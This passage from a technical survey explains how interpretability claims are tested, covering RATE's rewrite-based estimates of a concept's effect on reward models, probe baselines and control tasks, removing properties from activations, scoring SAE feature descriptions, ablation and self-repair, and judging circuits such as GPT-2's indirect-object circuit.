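RATE has the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original sentiment. It then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites. If Re(y, w) is text y rewritten to have W = w, the estimated effect for a text that starts with the concept is

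R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a text that starts without it

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both versions in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected typos, and the effect of the corrections cancels out. The average difference over all texts estimates the effect of the concept.

In an invented example, a reward model gives each film review 4 or 5 points for content, adds 1 point if the review is positive, adds 0.5 for polished prose, and subtracts 2 if the review contains typos. The true effect of positive sentiment is therefore 1 point. The rewriter always removes typos and polishes the prose.

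| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive, no typos | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B: positive, no typos | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| C: negative, typos | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| D: negative, typos | 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The naive estimate is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 points, three times the true effect. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives differences of 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5, or 2 points on average. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1 point for every review, which is correct.

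Reber and colleagues prove that, under two main assumptions, RATE is right on average and its error shrinks as the number of texts grows. The first assumption is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter polished the prose only when making a review positive. RATE would then estimate 1.5 points in the example, because the 0.5 for polish would no longer cancel out.

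The other assumption is that the effects of the concept and of the unwanted changes add up. Suppose the reward model gave the extra point for positive sentiment only to reviews without typos. Changing the sentiment would then have no effect on C and D as originally written, so the true average would be 0.5. RATE would still estimate 1, because it compares only versions without typos.

### What RATE found

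Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should not affect a reward model's score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became increasingly negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In one case, the original review scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6, so the single-rewrite method would have attributed a 2-point loss to the vowel.

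Another test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. As long reviews in the data became more likely to be positive, the RATE estimate again stayed close to zero, while the naive estimate rose sharply. In a further test, helpfulness probably had a real effect on the reward. The RATE estimate stayed nearly constant as helpful answers in the data became more complex, while the naive estimate grew.

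For several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One model they tested had been designed to correct this preference in another model. By RATE's estimate, it improved less than it first seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

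RATE's result for length needs some caution. A rewriter can change a text's sentiment while keeping most of the text the same, but it has to add content to make an answer longer. Changing the length may therefore add or remove useful explanation, in which case RATE measures the effect of length together with the effect of whatever the rewriter typically adds or removes. Nobody knows the true effect of length in a real reward model.

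### Judging a test of a concept's effect

The most basic check is to read a sample of the edits. Reber and colleagues found that some texts had no clear sentiment to reverse. When the rewriter tried to restore the supposed negative tone of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues used only datasets where the concept made sense for every text.

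Unwanted changes are harder to see. One check is to compare the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites, which should have the same distribution if the rewriter changed only the concept. A difference shows that something else changed, but matching distributions don't rule this out, because two unwanted changes can have opposite effects on the score. Another check is to vary how often the concept appears with some other property in the data, as in the typo experiment. If the estimate changes, the method is probably picking up the other property.

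Edits written by people need these checks too. CEBaB's labels show whether an edit to the opinion of the food also changed the opinion of the service, but they don't cover length or style. Many of the editors rewrote most of the text, so its length and style could easily have changed.

An average effect can be accurate for the texts tested and still not apply to others. Joshi and colleagues list inferring a global causal role from local sensitivity as a common way that claims go beyond the evidence. RATE therefore reports separate averages for texts that originally had the concept and texts that didn't, and Reber and colleagues found that these can differ substantially. For example, a reward model might score a helpful answer much lower when it is rewritten to be unhelpful, but score an unhelpful answer only slightly higher when it is rewritten to be helpful.

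Stable estimates across different mixtures of the same reviews don't show that the effect is the same in other kinds of text, such as medical advice. Testing that requires new texts of the relevant kind, and the rewrites of those texts need their own check. Similarly, results from a toxicity test that uses only short, blunt requests may not hold for long documents in which a single sentence is toxic.

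## Testing what information the activations carry

Researchers usually use probes to test information claims, such as the claim that the activations of a certain layer distinguish toxic requests from harmless ones.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

To build a toxicity probe, a researcher runs the model on requests that people have labelled toxic or harmless and saves the layer's activations h for each one. The researcher then fits a small classifier, often a linear one:

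P(toxic | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the model's own weights unchanged. If the probe does well on new requests, the layer carries information that predicts the label, in a form this kind of classifier can use.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations to detect whether a word starts a phrase. The probe was right 85.1% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time.

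A probe can also succeed by detecting something that accompanies the property, as when a toxicity probe detects group names. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a setup designed to make it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the intended concept. The trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

Even if a probe detects exactly the right property, the model may not use that property, as with the idle third unit in the toy network.

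### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn a task by memorising examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 labels, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels.

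Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

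The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one is much better at memorising random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. The two linear probes show that selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The probe on the first layer is slightly more accurate, but it may have had an advantage because individual words are easier to recognise there.

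Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that used prompts instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. This doubt seems justified, since the probe must get each word's identity from the activations before it can look up the label.

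Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as a standard baseline. They are most informative when they match a shortcut the probe might have taken. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so position alone could not explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

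### Removing a property from the activations

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can delete that direction with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Removing the direction a probe uses disables that probe, but a new probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its directions from the activations, and repeats until a new probe does little better than always giving the most common answer.

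"Amnesic Probing" used INLP to delete directions from BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions. Before any change, BERT was right about 94% of the time because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random deletion (%) |
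|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the boundary information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is strong, because deleting random dimensions did much less damage than removing part-of-speech information. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the drop in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests, because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove them, and deleting that many at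 random was nearly as destructive.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended. They gave the model back the correct value of the property and retrained its word-prediction layer. Performance recovered almost completely for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, apparently because the deletion had also removed other useful information.

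The result for phrase boundaries depended on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletion lowered it by less than half a point. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries at least when the predicted word is hidden.

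### Completeness and selectivity

A researcher can also change a property's value, for example from singular to plural, instead of removing the property. Either intervention can fail to alter the property fully or can alter other properties by accident. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses "completeness" for how fully an intervention alters the target property and "selectivity" for how little it alters others. Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" instead concerns memorisation by a probe.

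The experiments used sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT fills the blank with either "locks" or "lock". The verb should agree with "boy", so the target property is whether the subject is singular or plural. The other property is whether the nearer noun, "keys", is singular or plural. An intervention should change the target property without affecting the other property.

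Canby and colleagues measured both with validation probes, which they trained on separate data where the two properties were independent. Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention, P* the probabilities it should give, and δ half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For an intervention that changes the property to a new value,

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

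If the aim is to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For removal, the probe should have no idea which value is correct, so P* gives every value the same probability. With k possible values, the formula becomes

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*)

If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an attempted removal, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

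Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the validation probe's probabilities for the other property. It equals 1 − δ/m, where δ is the size of that change and m is the largest change possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, δ is 0.3, m is 0.9, and selectivity is about 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability despite having no side effects.

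| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
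| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These are the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. Making an intervention stronger generally raised completeness at first, but past a certain point selectivity fell. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

The low completeness of the removal methods may be partly due to the validation probes. INLP deletes the directions its classifiers find, while AlterRep uses the same classifiers to move the activations to the opposite value. Canby and colleagues point out that a singular sentence has a natural plural version, but no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probes therefore had no examples of successful removal, and their predictions for activations with number removed may be unreliable.

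Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Their method moves the activations in whatever direction most increases the logit of "are" relative to "is", so it doesn't need a probe to choose the direction. It was more reliable than earlier methods. This reliability is useful for controlling a model, but it is weak evidence about what information the model normally uses. The method searches for a change that will produce "are", so getting "are" does not show that the model ordinarily chooses its verbs by the number of the subject.

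### Why a null result is ambiguous

If an intervention on a property leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the property, or the intervention may have failed to remove it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the second possibility with a layer that holds two copies of a property y:

h = (y, y)

Suppose the activations store y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), so the original probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If later layers can also use the second copy, the output doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not need y. If later layers use only the first copy, performance collapses, even though the activations still contain y. Neither result shows whether the model could do the task without y.

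Jiang tested for this in small networks of five types. The tasks included parity (deciding whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far), tracking the order of three objects as they were rearranged, and counting open brackets. After Jiang deleted a single probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

The difference matters most for the first two tasks. Deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the networks hardly used the property. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in INLP. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their advantage over guessing. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%.

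The remaining combination, a type of network called Mamba on the parity task, lost 46% on average, with large differences between training runs. In one run, deleting 23 directions left a new probe barely better than chance, yet the network still solved the task. This does not prove that the network solved the task without using the property, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, and a nonlinear trace may have remained.

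A removed property may also reappear. Davies and Khakzar note that probes can often detect it in a later layer after researchers remove it from an early one. Stronger interventions can reduce this problem, but they may also damage other information, which would make a drop in performance ambiguous too.

Jiang recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting any ablation. This takes very little effort and catches the most obvious failures. A null result is much more convincing when the new probe performs at chance, the same intervention has worked on a property the model is known to use, and the output measure is sensitive enough to detect a small effect.

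Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where an intervention will have the largest effect. Jiang fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia to count brackets. The probe was most accurate in the last layer, at 98.8%, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

### Scoring a description of an SAE feature

Probes need labels for a property that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE produces features without labels. From an activation vector a, it computes feature values f and a reconstruction â:

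f = σ(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂f + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets many of the values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, ‖a − â‖² + λS(f). This formula does not depend on how the model uses the features.

A statement such as "this is the model's toxicity feature" therefore claims both that the description fits the text that activates the feature and that the feature is a real unit of the model, not just a convenient piece of the SAE's reconstruction.

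SAEs have too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each feature from examples of text that activates it. They then test how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the language model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

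A description can score well on selected examples and still be far too broad. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and its description covers those tokens and nine times as many others. The description correctly classifies every active token and 99.9% of the inactive ones, but nine out of ten tokens that fit it do not activate the feature. Someone who wants to use the feature to flag a concept needs to know how it behaves when the concept occurs at its natural rate.

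Heap and colleagues asked whether good scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They used a language model to describe 100 features from each SAE and to complete the fuzzing test with those descriptions. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced the numerical representation of each token with new random noise every time it occurred.

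The descriptions could still be correct. A random network receives different inputs for different words, so it can have a feature that is active only on "the", and the description "the word *the*" would be correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already consists of many elements that each occur rarely, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. The scores can therefore support the first claim, that the description fits, but give almost no support to the second.

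Heap and colleagues explicitly do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in their smaller models. They also cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. In their own results, the average scores don't reflect that features in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in random models mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

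### Whether SAE features are the model's own units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a set of features must be unique, complete and atomic to be the model's basic units. A set is atomic if none of its features can be split into simpler ones. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations.

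Leask and colleagues' first test, called stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information, and the combined SAE now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classed a feature as new if its direction was not very similar to any direction in the smaller SAE.

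In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE (about 43%) had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) gives the share missing from smaller SAEs as about one third. The figure depends on which SAEs one compares and how similar two directions must be to count as a match. One of the unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text that activated it.

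The second test makes it less likely that training larger SAEs would solve the problem of missing features. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, to break down the features of an SAE with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. On a sample of 1,000 features, a language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

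Such combinations arise partly because training penalizes active features. A small SAE may represent a French recipe with one feature for French and another for recipes. A larger SAE can learn a single feature for French recipes, which reduces the number of active features from two to one. The added feature is no more basic than the two it combines.

The evidence against atomic features is not conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may not be fully captured by the features it was broken into. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. But Joshi and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that an SAE will find a unique set of features. Mathematical results show that no method can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions. SAE training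 relies on the assumption that the right features are those that reconstruct the activations well with few active at once, which may not match how the model computes.

A decomposition can be useful without being unique, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This approach suits someone who needs a detector and can measure how well it works. But usefulness for a task doesn't justify calling a feature "the model's concept of Einstein", because an SAE of another size might divide the same activations differently.

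The evidence that SAEs are useful in practice is also mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary probes under difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the study as evidence that SAE features often fail to generalise. If the features were the concepts the model uses, one might expect them to be especially helpful when the data changed. The result does not rule out other uses, such as suggesting concepts that nobody thought to label.

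### Testing a description by changing the neuron

Knowing exactly when a neuron or feature is active does not tell us how it affects the output, as the AxBench steering scores illustrated. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore used two tests to evaluate descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL.

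The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the text that fits its description and on no other text. The interventional test checks whether the neuron has the causal effect its description implies. For example, if a neuron represents years, changing its value should change outputs that depend on which year the text mentions. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates on the observational test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect in the interventional test.

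The observational errors count directly against the descriptions, but the interventional result is harder to interpret. Lin and Liu point out that the experiment assumes single neurons are suitable units to change. If many neurons jointly represent the year, changing one may have no effect even if its description is accurate. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that this neuron matters by itself, but the model may still use the concept.

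## Testing which components produce a behaviour

A component claim is a claim that certain parts of a network produce a behaviour, for example that one attention head makes a model refuse. To test it, researchers have to change the components and measure what happens to the output. Knowing what a neuron responds to, or what information a layer carries, is not enough to show whether it produces the behaviour.

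### Sufficiency and necessity

"Produces" can mean that changing a component can bring the behaviour about (sufficiency) or that the behaviour fails without the component (necessity).

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour by copying its clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising and ablation test whether a component is necessary by replacing its activation in the clean run. Researchers can also test whether a whole circuit is sufficient by leaving it intact and replacing all activations outside it.

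| Test | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the clean value into the corrupted run | Behaviour appears | This value is enough, given everything else in the corrupted run | Other components may also be enough |
| Copy the clean value into the corrupted run | Behaviour does not appear | This value is not enough by itself | The component may work together with others |
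| Replace the value in the clean run | Behaviour fails | The model needs the component on these prompts | The replacement may have damaged something more general |
| Replace the value in the clean run | Behaviour continues | The model can manage without this one component | A backup may have done the work |
| Replace everything outside a circuit | Behaviour continues | The circuit is enough with the rest held at the replacement values | Another circuit may also be enough |

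Removing any large set of components usually does some harm, so a necessity test needs a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes a random set with the same number of heads and other parts, chosen from outside the circuit, and defines

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when intact, 90% with random heads removed, and 40% with the proposed refusal heads removed. The necessity of the proposed heads, calculated with refusal rates instead of accuracy, is (0.90 − 0.40)/0.95, or about 0.53.

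A circuit can pass this test because the model needs it for every task. The paper extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five models. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time), removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 5.4 points when the components were ranked in a different way.

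Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied across examples. The task's circuit typically covered about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example, compared with 89% for heads and blocks under the same ranking method. A researcher who claims to have found "the addition circuit" should therefore also remove it during other tasks and check whether it applies to most addition problems or only some.

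### Backup components and self-repair

In the toy network, where h₁ and h₂ both copy the input x and y = h₁ OR h₂, removing h₁ when x = 1 has no effect on y because h₂ is already 1. Removing an important component can also appear to have no effect because another component changes its behaviour in response, which is called self-repair.

Suppose we alter the toy network so that h₂ is 1 only if x = 1 and h₁ = 0. In a normal run with x = 1, h₁ alone produces the output and h₂ is 0. Setting h₁ to 0 changes h₂ to 1, so the output stays the same. Ordinary ablation of h₁ therefore gives the same result in the original and altered networks.

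The researcher can tell them apart by setting h₁ to 0 while holding h₂ at its value from the normal run. That value is 1 in the original network, so y stays at 1, but it is 0 in the altered network, so y falls to 0. This intervention measures the direct effect of h₁ on the output, whereas ordinary ablation measures its total effect, including the responses of later components.

*The Hydra Effect* compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of removing the layer, in a language model with 7 billion parameters and on prompts that ask for facts. For most prompts and layers, removing the layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would do, even though later layers build on earlier ones and would be expected to add to the damage. In one example, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than usual.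 Some late MLP blocks, which normally push against the model's preferred answer, also pushed less strongly.

If a layer directly adds 2 to the correct token's logit, but later layers add back 1.5 when it is removed, ablation lowers the logit by only 0.5. This compensation is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens and found imperfect repair for many heads in the later layers.

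A null result from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that the component is unused. Researchers can also measure its direct effect, ablate suspected backups at the same time, or search again for influential components after the ablation. The direct effect is relevant to explaining an ordinary run, in which h₁ produces the behaviour. The total effect is relevant to stopping the behaviour, and because it is zero here, deleting h₁ alone would not work.

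### The circuit for indirect object identification

Backup components first attracted wide attention through *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs indirect object identification. In this task, the model must work out that John, whom the sentence names twice, is giving something to Mary. GPT-2 small prefers the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

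A simple algorithm would solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To see whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only a chosen destination without passing through other heads. This shows whether one component affects another directly.

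1. They patched the path from each head to the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 contributed most to the correct answer. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output. Two other heads did the opposite and lowered the correct name's score.
2. They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 turned out to steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.
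3. They patched the paths into those four heads. The important sources were heads that detect the repetition, either by attending to the earlier "John" or by attending to the word after it. The latter are induction heads, which here too rely on earlier heads.

The experiments also tested what the heads do. If a name mover attended only to a given name, that name would be among the top five tokens in its output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

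Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, bringing the total to 26. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

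Wang and colleagues' explanation covers attention heads but not MLP blocks, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP block after the first is removed. It also does not fully explain how the four heads in layers 7 and 8 find the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that isn't repeated, then repeating the correct name should confuse it. Adding a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the wrong name, the rate was only 0.4%, so an extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, although, as Wang and colleagues admit, someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

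### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is replaced by its average value on the sentences with unrelated names. C \ K is the circuit without the components in K.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so that the circuit alone performs like the model.
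- Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of components in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same removals.
- Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to matter in some situation. There must be a set K for which removing v as well changes performance, so that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The original toy network shows why all three are needed. Let F be the output when x = 1, and set any unit outside the circuit to 0. Any subset that contains at least one of h₁ and h₂ reproduces y on every input, so six of the eight possible subsets are faithful.

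| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone, or h₂ alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| h₁ and h₃, or h₂ and h₃ | Yes | No | No |
| h₁ and h₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| h₁, h₂ and h₃ | Yes | Yes | No |
| h₃ alone | No | No | No |

The circuit with h₁ alone is incomplete because removing h₁ leaves it with no units, while the whole network still works through h₂ without h₁. Adding h₃ to the correct circuit violates minimality because removing h₃ never changes the output. The test result also depends on the replacement value. If the researcher sets the other units to 1 instead of 0, y is always 1, and h₁ alone no longer reproduces the network.

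For the GPT-2 circuit, the difference between F(M) and F(C) was 0.46, or 13% of the full logit difference, which is often reported as 87% faithfulness. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct answer had a difference of 0.1, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone, even though it is a less thorough explanation.

The circuits ranked differently on completeness. When random sets of heads were removed, or a whole class such as the name movers, the larger circuit still behaved like the model, while the simpler one did not. But a search for the most damaging sets found some on which the larger circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so both circuits are incomplete by that strict standard.

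Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, and the test lets the researcher choose K separately for each head. The results support the claim that these heads perform much of the task in this model, but not that the circuit contains everything the model uses.

### How many explanations can fit one network

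In the toy network, only one circuit is both complete and minimal. It is hard to confirm that the same is true of real networks, because researchers can check every possible circuit only in very small ones.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the units' activations. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

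They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations found in either direction were incompatible with each other, because they described different steps or placed the same steps in different units.

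When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

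These counts probably overstate the ambiguity that would remain after stricter testing. A circuit counted as valid if it gave the right outputs by itself, as six of the eight subsets do in our toy network. Many of the 85 circuits might fail a test of completeness or minimality. Some ambiguity would remain even then, because those tests select components, and a single circuit still had hundreds of interpretations of what its components compute.

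Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from tiny networks, but argue that anyone who thinks non-uniqueness disappears with size needs to show why. They also note that uniqueness may not matter if the explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. This is a fair point when any working circuit will do, but someone who claims that "the model computes XOR with these units, in these steps" has to rule out the other circuits that work.

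### Comparing circuit-finding methods

Searching for a circuit by hand, as Wang and colleagues did, is slow, and many automated methods now exist. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a track that compares these methods on four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it does well enough.

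The benchmark scores a circuit by the share of the model's behaviour it recovers:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 3 for N, −1 for ∅ and 2 for the proposed circuit, f is 3/4.

A larger circuit usually recovers more, so each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. The benchmark computes two scores from these circuits. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and f = 1, where 0 is best.

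CPR and CMD can favour different circuits. Leaving out heads that make the correct answer less likely, like those in the GPT-2 circuit, can push f above 1. This raises CPR but also increases the distance from the real model, which CMD measures. CPR is therefore better for finding components that help with a task, and CMD is better for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

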